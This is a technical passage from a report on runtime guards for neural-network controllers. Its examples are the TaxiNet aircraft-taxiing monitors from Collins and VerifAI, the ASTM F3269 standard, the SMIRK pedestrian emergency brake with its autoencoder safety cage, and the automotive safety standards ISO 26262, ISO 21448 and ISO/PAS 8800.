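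Designers can add a buffer for each of these errors, but a wingman eventually has to get close to the other aircraft. The soft constraints involve distances of 100 to 300 feet (roughly 30 to 90 m), so a filter with 100 m of buffers would keep the wingman out of formation. Slow approaches need much smaller buffers for braking and delay. At 10 feet per second (about 3 m/s), the braking distance is less than 1 m and a one-second delay adds 3 m. Flying slowly does not reduce a 30 m error in the reported position, however, so the accuracy of the position reports matters most.

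To address the objection, Hobbs and colleagues require the filter to work across the whole range of conditions that the envelope monitor permits, to tolerate noise and missing data, and to reject unreasonable inputs. A check against recent history would catch a lead aircraft that seemed to jump 500 m in a tenth of a second. It would probably not catch a steady error of 30 m, because every reading would look plausible.

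A second guard does not necessarily help either, because the network, the filter and the envelope monitor all receive the same position reports. The safety pilot is the exception because, as Hobbs and colleagues point out, the pilot can look out of the window and compare the view with the instruments. They make this check an explicit requirement. But the wingman in Have Leash is meant to stand in for an uncrewed aircraft, which would have no pilot on board to make the check. An uncrewed design would need another way to measure the distance that does not rely on the lead's reports, such as a radar or camera.

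The filter also depends on the flight controls to carry out its commands, so it cannot keep the aircraft safe if the autopilot that receives them is faulty. In April 2026, a YFQ-42, a prototype uncrewed combat aircraft, crashed because of a fault in a newly designed, high-performance autopilot, as the manufacturer's president explained in Aviation Week's *General Atomics President Explains Autopilot Fault In YFQ-42 Mishap*.

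## Monitoring an aircraft that taxis by camera

An aircraft that steers along a runway by camera needs a second way to measure its distance from the centreline, just as an uncrewed wingman would need a second way to measure its distance from the lead aircraft. In 2020 the avionics company Collins Aerospace demonstrated a guard with three such ways to measure distance from the centreline. The guard supervised TaxiNet, an experimental neural network that Boeing developed for DARPA's Assured Autonomy programme.

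TaxiNet receives images from a camera on the right wing. From each one it estimates the cross-track error, which is the aircraft's distance from the centreline in metres, and the heading error, which is the angle between the aircraft's direction and the runway's. A conventional controller turns these two numbers into a steering angle. *SAVER* (2024), a paper on a verification tool, gives the formula for a Cessna 208B Grand Caravan taxiing at 5 m/s:

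φ = −0.74p − 0.44θ

Here φ is the steering angle, p is the cross-track error and θ is the heading error in degrees. If the aircraft is 5 m off the line and pointing 10° away from it, the controller steers 8.1° back. If the network wrongly reports both errors as zero, the controller has no way to detect the mistake and steers straight ahead, towards the edge of the runway.

### How often the network failed

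Boeing required the aircraft to stay within 1.5 m of the centreline. In *Formal Analysis and Redesign of a Neural Network-Based Aircraft Taxiing System*, Fremont, Chiu and colleagues (2020) tested an early version of TaxiNet in more than 4,000 simulated 30-second runs, in varied weather and at different times of day. The aircraft started up to 8 m from the centreline, so they gave it ten seconds to come within 1.5 m and required it to stay there. It met this requirement in only 55% of the runs and left the runway in 9%.

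TaxiNet did badly in the dim light of early morning and at a point about 1,450 m down the runway, where another runway crosses and the markings disappear. It also did badly on clear afternoons. Fremont and colleagues suspected the aircraft's own shadow, which moves across the camera's view after noon. When they switched off shadows in the simulator, the afternoon fluctuations disappeared. When they gave the controller the true position instead of the network's estimates, all the runs that had failed succeeded, so the fault was in the network.

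Retraining on more varied images raised the success rate to as much as 83%. Another version, trained with a larger share of images from around the intersection and the start of the runway, succeeded in 86% of runs and left the runway in 0.5%. Fremont and colleagues call the remaining failure rate clearly too high for a safety-critical system, and note that TaxiNet is a simple prototype that nobody intends to deploy. It is a useful test case for guards because it fails often and its failures are well understood.

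### The Collins guard

The guard follows the Simplex architecture. Cofer (2020), in *Run-Time Assurance Architecture for Learning-Enabled Systems*, explains why Collins chose it. Aviation software rules require evidence that a program does what its requirements state and nothing else. Developers cannot produce this evidence for a network because they cannot trace its behavior to those requirements. The network may therefore still behave unexpectedly, but the guard should stop this from affecting safety.

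Three of the guard's monitors estimate the cross-track error without using the network. A fourth checks whether the network is working on familiar images.

| Monitor | Method | When the guard uses it |
|---|---|---|
| Satellite positioning | Adds up GPS velocity over time | By preference |
| Computer vision | Finds the centreline by detecting edges and patterns | When GPS is unavailable or has the larger error |
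| Inertial sensors | Adds up measured acceleration over time | When neither of the others is available |
| Network confidence | Checks whether the image is representative of the training data | To allow recovery after the guard has intervened |

The order of preference reflects how errors grow. A steady error of 0.05 m/s in the sideways velocity adds up to 3 m in a minute. An error in acceleration accumulates twice, first into velocity and then into position, so an error of 0.01 m/s² puts the position off by half a metre after ten seconds and 18 m after a minute. The inertial monitor can therefore cover only brief gaps. To limit the drift, the computer-vision estimate periodically resets the GPS position, and the inertial monitor starts from the best estimate available from the other two.

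A selector continually picks the monitor with the highest confidence. This works as long as each monitor's confidence is justified. If the vision software misidentified a long crack as the centreline and reported a small error, the selector could pick its estimate over a correct GPS estimate. The reset would then copy the mistake into the GPS monitor. The monitors use different methods, but because of these links, they do not always fail independently.

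### Why the guard can order the aircraft to slow down

The selected estimate goes to a contingency manager, which commands NORMAL, SLOW or HALT based on where the aircraft is and where it would stop if it braked. NORMAL leaves the network in charge of performance, and HALT stops the aircraft. SLOW shortens the stopping distance and, as Cofer explains, gives the network time to improve its estimate and the monitor time to become more certain.

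As an illustration, suppose an aircraft taxis at 13 m/s (about 25 knots), can brake at 2 m/s² and must stay within 5 m of the centreline. If it is heading 5° away from the line when it brakes, it travels 42 m before stopping and drifts 3.7 m sideways, so the manager must trigger braking by the time the aircraft is 1.3 m off the line. At half the speed, the aircraft stops in under 11 m and drifts only 0.9 m, so the manager can trigger braking as late as 4.1 m off the line.

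SLOW need not reduce safety either. If the aircraft brakes equally hard for both commands, SLOW is effectively the start of a HALT that the manager can still cancel. If the network corrects its course during the braking, the aircraft continues at the lower speed. If it does not, the brakes stay on and the aircraft stops where an immediate HALT would have stopped it. The manager only has to choose between continuing and stopping before the braking pauses.

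A guard that could only stop the aircraft would be simpler, but a stationary aircraft blocks the runway for others. Cofer lists avoiding unnecessary stops among the aircraft's safety requirements, along with staying on the runway. Even rare false alarms can add up. If a monitor makes ten checks per second, each with an independent one in 10,000 chance of a false alarm, a three-minute taxi involves 1,800 checks and has about a one in six chance of at least one needless intervention.

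Collins's confidence check helps the aircraft resume normal taxiing. If the check finds that the images again resemble the training data, that is a reason to lift the manager's temporary SLOW or HALT. The check doesn't need to be as reliable as it would if it were the main defence, because the position monitors keep running and can intervene again.

*Statistical Analysis and Runtime Monitoring for an AI-based Autonomous Centerline Tracking System*, by NASA researchers He and Schumann, describes a guard that considers switching to a second taxiing network before it uses the conventional fallback. The two networks have different weaknesses. One has a small bias on one side of the centreline, while the other does better there but makes substantial errors when the aircraft is far to the opposite side. If the active network no longer meets its requirements, the guard checks whether the other can,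 and it uses the fallback only if neither can. The aircraft stops less often, but the guard relies on earlier analysis of where each network works, and both may fail in some conditions.

### Tests and proofs

To test the guard, the Collins team deliberately trained networks badly. One was trained only on morning images and then steered the aircraft at four in the afternoon. Another was trained only on afternoon images and steered at noon. According to Cofer, the monitor intervened to maintain safety in both cases, issuing SLOW and HALT commands based on the predicted cross-track error. Collins Aerospace published videos of a defective network with and without the guard.

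The defect was realistic, since a gap in the training data caused some of TaxiNet's real failures. Because the monitors measured position, they needed no information about what was wrong with the network, and this is the main advantage of the approach. But the demonstration consists of a few runs, and Cofer reports no rates of missed dangers or needless stops. The tests also introduced faults only in the network, not in the monitors. A test with a drifting GPS estimate or misleading runway markings would have been harder for the guard.

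Collins also used mathematical proof for the selector and the contingency manager. Engineers wrote a formal specification of each, and a synthesis tool generated the program and a proof that it meets the specification. This rules out programming errors such as sending NORMAL when the specified rule requires HALT. Cofer does not list the specified properties, so it is unclear how much of the desired behaviour the proofs cover.

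A tool called AGREE checked how the parts fit together, using contracts that state what each component guarantees if its assumptions hold. For example, a position monitor's contract could guarantee that the true position lies within the reported margin of error, assuming that the sensor is as accurate as specified. The manager's contract could guarantee a timely HALT, assuming that the margin is right. The tool can then prove that the aircraft stays on the runway if every contract holds, but not that the GPS receiver is accurate or that the brakes will work as well on a wet runway as the braking profile predicts. Cofer also describes a safety case, built with the Resolute tool, that connects such claims to a model of the architecture.

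### Learning a monitor from simulation

In *Formal Analysis of AI-Based Autonomy* (Torfah, Junges and colleagues, 2021), researchers at the University of California tried a monitor that uses the conditions around the aircraft, not its measured position, to predict whether TaxiNet is about to fail. Engineers can easily state that the aircraft should stay near the centreline, but they do not know in advance which combinations of light, weather and runway surface will make the network fail. The group therefore used its open-source toolkit, VerifAI, to learn these combinations from simulated runs.

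The process starts with a program in Scenic, a language for describing possible scenes. The taxiing program picks a time between 6 am and 6 pm and one of six cloud types, and adds rain in a third of cases. It places the aircraft up to 8 m either side of the centreline, anywhere along the first 2,000 m of runway, and turned up to 30° from the runway's direction. Each set of choices produces one scene, which a flight simulator renders as camera images while TaxiNet steers.

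VerifAI then checks each run against a property. Torfah and colleagues first give the example that the cross-track error should not exceed 2.5 m for more than 10 time steps. For the experiment, they instead required the aircraft to come within 2.5 m of the line in at most ten seconds and stay there, which allows for starting positions far from the line.

The next step is to choose what the monitor may observe. The simulator provides the aircraft's exact position, but a monitor in operation would not have it. The data must also be reliable, so Torfah and colleagues suggest using the weather and the time of day but not the camera images or the network's output. The toolkit then cuts each run into short windows. A window of one step is enough for the time of day, while a window of ten steps can show whether the aircraft has been rolling over skid marks for a while or has only crossed a small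 patch.

The program learns from windows labelled safe or unsafe. Each label depends on later time steps, because an alarm at the moment of failure would come too late. In the experiment, a window was labelled safe if, after a gap of five time steps, the property held in at least eight of the next ten. The label at step 20, for instance, depends on steps 26 to 35. If the property holds in only seven of those steps, the program learns that the conditions at step 20 call for an alarm, even if the aircraft is still on the centreline then. The gap gives the fallback time to act, and allowing two bad steps keeps brief deviations from counting as failures.

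Identical observations can lead to different outcomes. Of two runs at 3 pm under a clear sky, one may go well while the other leaves the runway. VerifAI can label all such windows unsafe, which produces more false alarms, or average their margins. Even a coarse division into 16 times of day, 6 cloud types, 4 levels of rain, 8 starting positions and the presence or absence of skid marks gives 6,144 combinations. The group ran only 500 simulations, too few to record exactly which combinations are safe. They therefore trained decision trees, which generalise from the examples through a series of simple questions, and weighted the training to miss fewer runway departures, even if that meant more false alarms.

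### What the learned monitor found

The first decision tree used only the weather, the time and the starting position. It raised most of its alarms between noon and 6 pm in clear weather and far fewer under heavy cloud. It had detected the shadow problem that Fremont and colleagues had diagnosed by hand, although shadows were not among its inputs.

But in many runs the aircraft still left the runway near the markers 1,000 feet along it, where a long stretch of black skid marks covered the white line. Torfah and colleagues added skid marks to the monitor's inputs and lengthened the window to ten steps. The new monitor raised an alarm after ten steps on the marks and switched to a simple controller, which stood in for a human pilot and steered the aircraft back to the centre. Once the aircraft had left the marks, TaxiNet took over again.

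The researchers show these improvements in example runs and do not report how often either monitor missed a failure or raised a false alarm. Methods of this kind can come with a statistical guarantee that, given enough training data, the monitor will probably be right in most runs. For a monitor trained in simulation, that guarantee covers only runs drawn from the simulated scenes, and it is hard to know how well those scenes match a real airport.

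A monitor can learn that clear afternoons are dangerous only if someone has decided to record the time and the cloud cover. The skid marks show how much depends on this choice of inputs. Fremont and colleagues had originally included a tyre mark in their scenes but removed it because it had a negligible effect on TaxiNet. That conclusion was reasonable for one mark but did not hold for a long run of them.

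### Measuring position or predicting failure

A position monitor can detect a deviation whatever its cause. *Reconciling Safety Measurement and Dynamic Assurance* (2024) names two of the many events that could make a taxiing aircraft leave the side of the runway: markings the camera cannot see, and a controller fault that steers it away from the line. The Collins monitors could detect both. A monitor that checks only weather and skid marks could predict some cases of obscured markings, but it would miss the controller fault because nothing outside the aircraft has changed.

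Predicting failures can give much more warning than monitoring position. If TaxiNet is known to fail on clear afternoons, a guard can keep it switched off at those times before the aircraft moves, which avoids a stop on the runway. This guard also works without GPS. The position monitor can react only once the aircraft is off course or heading that way. At 13 m/s with a heading error of 5°, the aircraft is already moving sideways at more than 1 m/s.

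Updating the network also affects the two kinds of monitor differently. Fremont and colleagues' retraining removed the weakness on clear afternoons, so a monitor trained on the old network would keep raising alarms that are no longer necessary. Worse, it would not account for any new weaknesses. Every update therefore requires new simulations and a new predictive monitor, whereas the Collins position monitors could stay as they are. For a system whose network changes often, this is a strong argument for making the position monitor the main guard and using prediction to decide where and when to allow the network to steer.

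### The ASTM F3269 standard

Collins based its guard on the first edition of ASTM F3269, *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Flight Behavior* (2017), a nine-page document for uncrewed aircraft. It advised designers to keep the fallback's commands as simple as practical and to minimise needless interventions, since false alarms undermine users' confidence. If the fallback takes over repeatedly during one mission, the supervised function may not be working properly.

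The second edition, ASTM's *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (2021), may also apply to parts of crewed aircraft and to ground systems. It calls the untrusted part the complex function and surrounds it with four kinds of trusted components. An input manager checks incoming data for consistency. A safety monitor watches the complex function, the aircraft or both. One or more recovery functions can keep the aircraft safe. A switch passes on the output that the monitor selects. In the taxiing example, TaxiNet is the complex function, and slowing and halting are recovery functions. A human can also act as the complex function or as a recovery function.

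The standard distinguishes the limit the aircraft must never cross from the threshold at which the monitor acts. Crossing the limit counts as a failure of the guard. In the worked example above, the limit was always 5 m, while the threshold was 1.3 m at full speed and 4.1 m at half speed. The standard allows such moving thresholds if designers determine them in advance.

*ASTM F3269*, by Nagarajan, Kannan and colleagues, who worked on the revision, explains two demanding requirements as they stood in the draft. First, every condition in which the complex function will operate must have a monitor that can detect its misbehaviour and a recovery function that can keep the aircraft safe. If either is missing, the designers must supply it or forbid operation in that condition. For example, a camera-guided aircraft could not rely on inertial sensors for a ten-minute taxi in fog without GPS. Second,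 the guard's components must meet the level of assurance that the complex function would otherwise have needed. If a steering failure could be catastrophic, the monitor, the switch and the fallback must all meet the strictest level.

The revision also added an architecture for several monitors, which may recommend different responses. The designer must set priorities so that the switch receives only one choice. Collins's selector did something similar for its position estimates in 2020. Another aim was to let manufacturers upgrade the complex function after certification with little change to the approval. This could make frequent retraining practical, provided the guard does not depend on the particular network.

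ASTM's catalogue lists the 2021 edition of F3269 as active, and there appears to be no later one. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) does not appear to have formally accepted the standard as a way to comply with its rules. The FAA can use a public notice to announce that it has accepted an ASTM standard, as it did with *Accepted Means of Compliance; Remote Identification of Unmanned Aircraft*, which also added conditions. According to the 2021 edition, no accepted formal guidance existed for certifying commercial uncrewed aircraft with complex functions.

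Regulators have nevertheless taken part in the work. One of Nagarajan's co-authors was an FAA software specialist who contributed the standard's example of a machine-learning autopilot. NASA's *Run Time Assurance as an Alternate Concept to Contemporary Development Assurance Processes* came out of a joint NASA and FAA search for other ways to assure airborne systems. Brat and Pai (2023) published preliminary recommendations for NASA in *Runtime Assurance of Aeronautical Products*. For now, a manufacturer can use F3269 to structure its argument but would still have to persuade the regulator case by case.

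### Whether the guard is simpler than the network

The guard must meet the assurance level that the network cannot, so the approach makes sense only if the guard is easier to verify than the network. Cofer raised this as a potential problem, asking whether engineers can define monitors and a safe backup that are less complex to verify than the learned component.

For taxiing with a good GPS signal, it is largely true that the guard is easier to verify than the network. The network in *Quantifying Assurance in Learning-enabled Systems* (2020) has about 100 layers and more than two million adjustable parameters. The GPS monitor adds up velocities and compares the result with a runway database, which conventional methods can verify, and the fallback applies the brakes. One reason not to steer by GPS as well, even though the guard already estimates the aircraft's position, is that steering needs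 more accuracy than guarding. A guard whose estimate is wrong by a metre can still keep an aircraft on a wide runway, but that estimate would be of little use for steering within a 1.5 m tolerance.

The camera is most valuable when GPS fails, but the guard is then hardest to verify because it depends on conventional computer vision, which also needs visible markings and may struggle with shadows and skid marks. If the vision monitor fails too, only the drifting inertial estimate is left. Engineers can trace every line of an edge detector's code to a requirement, but that doesn't establish that the edge it finds is the centreline. Defining a centreline for a program is difficult in the same way as defining "pedestrian", though less so because runway markings follow a standard.

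The learned monitor is a small decision tree, so an engineer can read it and see that it flags the network as unreliable on clear afternoons. Whether it flags every condition it should is still a statistical question, as is the reliability of the network. Torfah and colleagues accept that such a monitor must be more trustworthy than the system it supervises, and point out that adding inputs to make it more accurate can make it harder to understand.

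Engineers can derive the monitor by formal analysis instead of learning it from data. Pasareanu (2024), in *Formal Verification and Run-time Monitoring for Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems*, proposes replacing the network and its surroundings with much simpler mathematical models. A model checker can then work out what conditions the network's outputs must meet for the whole system to stay safe, and a monitor enforces those conditions in operation. *Assumption Generation for the Verification of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems* (2023) applies this kind of analysis to a 24-layer version of TaxiNet, using a simplified aircraft model with an error state for leaving the taxiway. Such a monitor has a firmer basis than one learned from 500 runs, but its reliability depends on how closely the simplified models match the real system.

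The fallback matters as much as the monitor. The ground-collision system for fighters, which F3269 uses as its first example, needs only one fixed manoeuvre. At the time of its report, NASA credited the system with saving nine lives in service. An aircraft on a runway also has a simple fallback, which is to brake. Collins's next project under the DARPA programme was collision avoidance in flight, where a monitor has to predict how other aircraft will move and the fallback is a program for avoiding them. That guard may still be simpler than the network it supervises, but the difference in complexity is much smaller than on the ground.

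## Rejecting unfamiliar images in a pedestrian emergency brake

A car's automatic emergency brake can't brake whenever its guard detects a problem, as a taxiing aircraft can, because needless braking is itself a hazard. SMIRK is an emergency brake that uses a neural network to find pedestrians in camera images, and its guard discards detections that look unlike the training data. A group of Swedish companies and research institutes built it for a driving simulator. Borg, Henriksson and colleagues (2022) published it as open-source software with a complete safety case in *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe*. They believe this was the first fully public safety case for a machine-learning component in driver assistance. They stress that nobody should use SMIRK in a real vehicle.

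SMIRK's radar tracks objects ahead and calculates the time to collision. If this is less than four seconds, SMIRK sends the latest camera image to a detector based on YOLOv5, a widely used object-detection network. If the detector finds a pedestrian, the guard, called a safety cage, checks whether the image resembles the training data and applies simple rules, such as rejecting pedestrians who appear to be in the air. SMIRK brakes at full power only if the detection passes these checks.

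### Missed pedestrians and ghost braking

The hazard analysis identified two hazards. The first is that SMIRK misses a pedestrian. The harm is likely to be fatal, but the driver can still brake, so the team rated the driver's ability to control the situation as high. The second is that SMIRK brakes for something that is not a pedestrian, which the team calls ghost braking. The harm can also be fatal, and the driver has almost no chance to prevent it. *Exploring the Assessment List for Trustworthy AI* (2021), an earlier paper on SMIRK, identifies rear-end collisions as the danger of ghost braking.

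The first rating is generous, because an emergency brake matters most when the driver has not noticed the pedestrian, which is also when the driver is least likely to make up for a missed detection.

The system safety requirement covers both hazards by stating that SMIRK must brake if, and only if, a collision with a pedestrian is imminent. Borg and colleagues split this into two requirements on the network and its guard. The "if" becomes a requirement to identify pedestrians whenever the radar reports less than four seconds to collision. The "only if" becomes a requirement to reject false detections that do not resemble the training data, which is why SMIRK has a guard. This second requirement is narrower than the original goal. A life-size figure on an advertising board might closely resemble the training data, so SMIRK could brake for it without violating the requirement.

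All of this applies only within SMIRK's operational design domain (ODD), the stated conditions in which a system is meant to work. The team kept it deliberately small:

- The road is a single-lane rural asphalt road with clear markings, a gravel shoulder and open fields.
- The car travels at no more than 70 km/h, with no other traffic.
- At most one pedestrian is present, either standing still or moving in a straight line at a constant speed below 15 km/h.
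- It is daytime, with clear weather and the sun overhead.

The ODD includes no other traffic, so a rear-end collision cannot happen within it. The analysis of ghost braking therefore matters mainly for the busier roads that a successor to SMIRK would have to handle.

### The numbers the network must meet

The requirements section of the safety case sets six numerical targets for objects with less than four seconds to collision:

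| Quantity | Target | Distance |
|---|---|---|
| Pedestrians identified | 93% | Within 80 m |
| Pedestrians missed | At most 7% | Within 50 m |
| False detections per image | At most 0.1% | Within 80 m |
| Sequences of five images with more than one miss | At most 1% | Within 80 m |
| Error in the pedestrian's position | At most 50 cm | Within 80 m |
| Processing speed | At least 10 images per second | – |

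The network must also work for pedestrians of any size and appearance and in any upright pose. People sitting or lying on the road are outside its scope. The 80 m range fits the speed limit, since a car at 70 km/h covers 78 m in four seconds.

The target for sequences is stricter than it looks. If the network missed 7% of images at random, about 4.2% of five-image sequences would contain more than one miss. To keep that share to 1%, it could miss only about 3.3% of images. Real misses also tend to cluster, because consecutive images are similar.

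Borg and colleagues adapted most of these targets from earlier research on pedestrian detection. The 93% figure comes from an example in the AMLAS guidance, discussed below, and they tested whether it suited SMIRK. They did not calculate the targets from an acceptable rate of accidents.

*Use case application of PD ISO/PAS 8800 for machine learning (ML) components* (Hawkins, 2025) describes how to derive such targets from the risk to the vehicle, using the example of a network that has to recognise stop signs. Engineers first decide how many missed signs are acceptable per 1,000 miles. They divide this by the number of signs the vehicle will encounter in that distance, which gives the acceptable probability of missing any one sign. Each sign appears in many images, so they work out how many detections the vehicle needs before it acts, and how far from the sign it must start braking. The resulting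 requirement is that the network correctly detects the sign in 95% of images within 80 m of it.

Hawkins leaves out the intermediate figures, so the numbers here are only illustrative. Suppose one missed sign per 1,000 miles is acceptable and the vehicle passes 100 signs in that distance, so it may miss 1% of them. If it must detect a sign in at least three of five images and the misses are independent, the network can miss about one image in ten. But if a branch hides the sign in all five images, the extra images do not help. If all misses were like this, the network could miss only one image in a hundred, a requirement ten times stricter than if misses were independent.

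### Scoring an image by how well a network can redraw it

SMIRK's out-of-distribution (OOD) check uses an autoencoder, a neural network that compresses an image and then reconstructs it. SMIRK's autoencoder compresses the image by about 97%, to 1,024 numbers. These are too few to store every detail, so it has to rely on regularities in its training images. It should therefore reconstruct familiar kinds of images well and unfamiliar ones badly.

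The score is the mean squared error, which is the average squared difference between the original pixels and the reconstructed ones. For example, an image might have just three pixels, with brightness 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8. If the autoencoder returns 0.25, 0.45 and 0.8, the error is (0.0025 + 0.0025 + 0)/3, or about 0.0017. If it returns 0.3, 0.4 and 0.8, the error is about 0.0067. SMIRK's threshold is 0.004, so the guard would accept the image in the first case and reject it in the second.

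The team chose the threshold using a validation set that included some images of cylinders as outliers. They set it so that the number of rejected images roughly equals the number of outliers. With 100 cylinder images, for example, the threshold would reject the 100 images with the highest errors. If some of these show pedestrians, the same number of cylinders get through. The method is simple, but it gives equal weight to rejecting a pedestrian and accepting a cylinder, although the hazard analysis rated these mistakes differently. The threshold also depends on how many cylinder images the team happened to include.

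The team also had to choose which part of the image to score. They first scored the whole image, which showed promise for detecting nightfall or heavy fog, but an object such as a cone changed the overall error too little. They then tried three ways of cropping the image and chose to stretch the contents of the detector's bounding box to a standard shape. The check therefore tests whether the object looks familiar and is less suited to detecting that the car has left its ODD.

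The autoencoder also could not reliably tell cylinders from pedestrians at close range. Borg and colleagues attribute this to a shortage of close-up training images, and they switched the check off for objects less than 10 m away.

### What happens after a rejection

When the guard rejects a detection, SMIRK does not brake, and the driver remains in control as the fallback. SMIRK has no user interface, so it does not notify the driver that it detected a possible pedestrian and rejected the detection.

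A rejection is also permanent. Because the ODD allows only one object at a time, the team adopted the rule "once an anomaly, always an anomaly". Later images therefore cannot correct the mistake if the guard wrongly rejects a pedestrian, whereas a detector that misses a pedestrian in one image can still find the pedestrian in the next, a tenth of a second later.

The check can only reduce ghost braking. It runs after the detector has reported a pedestrian, so it can only remove detections, and wrongly removing one increases the risk that the car fails to brake for a real pedestrian. *Unifying Evaluation of Machine Learning Safety Monitors* (2022) studies the opposite design, in which a car stops whenever its monitor detects an anomaly. That design can protect a pedestrian the detector has missed, but every false alarm causes ghost braking.

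### Results with and without the check

The team generated its data from eight human figures and five geometric shapes in the simulator. The development data contained two men, one woman and the cylinder. The final verification data contained a businesswoman, a child, a male construction worker, a cube and a pyramid, all new to the network. Engineers from a company that had not developed the network ran the final tests on 208,884 images.

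| Quantity | Target | Without the check | With the check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrians identified within 80 m | At least 93% | 96.1% | 94.4% |
| Pedestrians missed within 50 m | At most 7% | 0.18% | 3.2% |
| False detections per image within 80 m | At most 0.1% | 0.21% | 0.015% |
| Sequences with more than one miss within 80 m | At most 1% | 0.13% | 2.3% |

The check worked as intended, rejecting every geometric shape and reducing the number of false detections within 80 m from 330 to 23. Without it, SMIRK made twice as many false detections as the target allowed. The remaining false detections were of real pedestrians. The team counted them as false because the area shared by the predicted and true boxes was less than half of the total area the boxes covered, but braking for these pedestrians would still be correct.

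The guard caused 2,762 additional missed detections, all within 50 m, raising the misses at that range from 165 to 2,927. It discarded about nine correct detections for every false one it removed. That ratio partly reflects the data, since 97% of the images contained a pedestrian and most images from a real road would not. But the number of misses does not depend on how many shapes the team included.

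Borg and colleagues conclude that SMIRK met all its requirements. For sequences, however, they use a limit of 3% in their results tables but 1% in the requirements section, and they do not explain the difference. Under the 1% limit, the network passes on its own but fails when the check is added.

Misses of the construction worker, the adult man in the verification data, rose from 54 to 2,600, which accounts for 92% of the total increase. The child accounts for another 203 and the businesswoman for only 13. The detector had recognised the construction worker almost every time, but the guard then rejected detections of him, probably because he looked least like the three people in the development data. In an earlier test with a woman and a man in casual or business casual clothes, the guard had rejected only 20 correct detections within 80 m while removing 431 false ones.

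The guard correctly identified the construction worker as unfamiliar, but braking should depend only on whether the image shows a pedestrian. If a detector generalises well to new people, a guard that rejects them for being unfamiliar does not help it.

Tests of the whole system did not expose this problem. In 25 simulated scenarios with a pedestrian, SMIRK braked at the first opportunity every time and avoided a collision in 23. In the other two, the pedestrian started only 15 or 20 m from the car. SMIRK never braked for a shape in 13 further scenarios. It also passed variants of all the scenarios with slightly altered numbers. But the construction worker appeared in only four of the 25 scenarios, too few to reveal an error that affects a few per cent of images.

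### The safety argument in six stages

The safety case follows AMLAS, a method that Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues (2021) set out in *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* at the University of York. It calls for 34 documents, from the system safety requirements to the test results, and provides patterns for connecting them into an argument. Each stage supports one part:

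| Stage | What the argument must establish | Evidence for SMIRK |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Scoping | Which system requirements the learned component has to meet | Hazard analysis, system description and ODD |
| 2. Requirements | The component's own requirements correctly express the system's | A formal inspection by the project partners |
| 3. Data | The data are relevant, complete, balanced and accurate | Data requirements, generation scripts and automated checks |
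| 4. Learning | The developers chose a suitable model and it passes their tests | A development log and internal test results |
| 5. Verification | The model meets its requirements on data kept out of development | Independent tests |
| 6. Deployment | The component works in the whole system and continues to do so | Simulated scenarios, an error log and the safety cage |

Monitoring in operation enters at stage 6, where the argument must show that the requirements are met in the planned scenarios and will still be met during use. The second part depends on a log of errors the developers expect. For these errors, the design must provide sufficient monitoring of wrong inputs and outputs and an acceptable response. In SMIRK's safety case, the safety cage provides both the monitoring and the response, which is to leave the driver in control.

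That answer is incomplete because the log omits the guard's rejection of the construction worker, which caused most of the misses within 50 m. The log does include pedestrians who are partly out of view, distant children and the autoencoder's poor performance at close range. The monitor produces these errors itself, so monitoring the detector's images cannot reveal them. AMLAS made the problem easy to find, because it led the team to publish results for each group of pedestrians.

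### What the three road-vehicle standards cover

ISO 26262, the main safety standard for electrical and electronic systems in cars, covers malfunctions, such as a broken camera or a programming error. Engineers rate each hazardous event by its severity, how often the situation occurs and how well the driver can control it. These ratings determine an integrity level from A to D, with D the most demanding, or "QM" if ordinary quality management is enough.

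A system can be dangerous without malfunctioning. For example, SMIRK's network could mistake a traffic cone for a person even if the camera and computer work perfectly. ISO 21448 covers hazards like this, caused by insufficiencies in the intended function, and also covers foreseeable misuse by drivers. Under the standard, developers should reduce the risk from known hazardous scenarios and search for unknown ones. It does not cover deliberate attacks.

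*The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (Abbaspour, Mahadevan and colleagues, 2026) shows how ISO 26262 and ISO 21448 can lead to different conclusions about the same function. Its example is a system that lets drivers take their hands off the wheel on motorways. On a similar road close to a motorway, the system might wrongly locate the car on the motorway and offer the function. The paper rates this hazard as QM under ISO 26262, partly because the driver remains responsible, but with the same severity and controllability, ISO 21448 requires a further assessment of the remaining risk.

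They then derive requirements for the AI that checks the car's location. It must calculate its confidence that the car is within the ODD at least five times per second. If the confidence falls below 0.80, the system must request a driver alert and controlled braking within 100 ms. The AI must also be 99% accurate and make no more than one wrong classification in ten hours. The second limit is far stricter, because at five checks per second, 99% accuracy would allow 1,800 errors in the 180,000 checks made over ten hours. Abbaspour and colleagues present the derivation as a proof of concept. They propose testing the resulting risk against a target such as one undesired event per million kilometres and tightening the thresholds if the risk is too high.

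The third document, ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), known as ISO/PAS 8800, adapts the other two standards to AI. It also applies when AI serves as the safety mechanism, as SMIRK's autoencoder does. Its clause on operation covers the following activities:

- planning for safety during use and periodically re-evaluating the safety argument;
- technical safety measures, guidance for users and prevention of misuse;
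- collecting data from vehicles on the road and evaluating the risks they reveal;
- countermeasures, including retraining, renewed validation and renewed approval.

According to Abbaspour and colleagues, manufacturers need a way to respond to unacceptable risks, and a modified AI system needs new approval before it returns to use. Hawkins writes that developers must specify during design what the AI system needs to support these measures. For SMIRK, this could mean recording every rejected detection so that engineers can identify which were pedestrians. *Taming Silent Failures* (2025) proposes a similar loop, in which a monitor logs violations and engineers use them to improve the model or its safety specification.

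ISO/PAS 8800 does not specify which monitor manufacturers must use or how reliable it must be. ISO says AI has too many applications, and changes too quickly, for such detailed requirements. An annex in the August 2024 draft covers out-of-distribution data and monitoring of the surroundings, but only as information. ISO/PAS 8800 also leaves hazard analysis to the other standards. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) objects that ISO/PAS 8800 assumes someone has already translated the vehicle's acceptable risk into error rates for the AI. The paper argues that this has not been done for cars that drive themselves but can ask a person to take over. *I'm Sorry Driver, I'm Afraid I Can't Do That* (2026) finds the solutions in both ISO/PAS 8800 and ISO 21448 incomplete for language models in vehicles.

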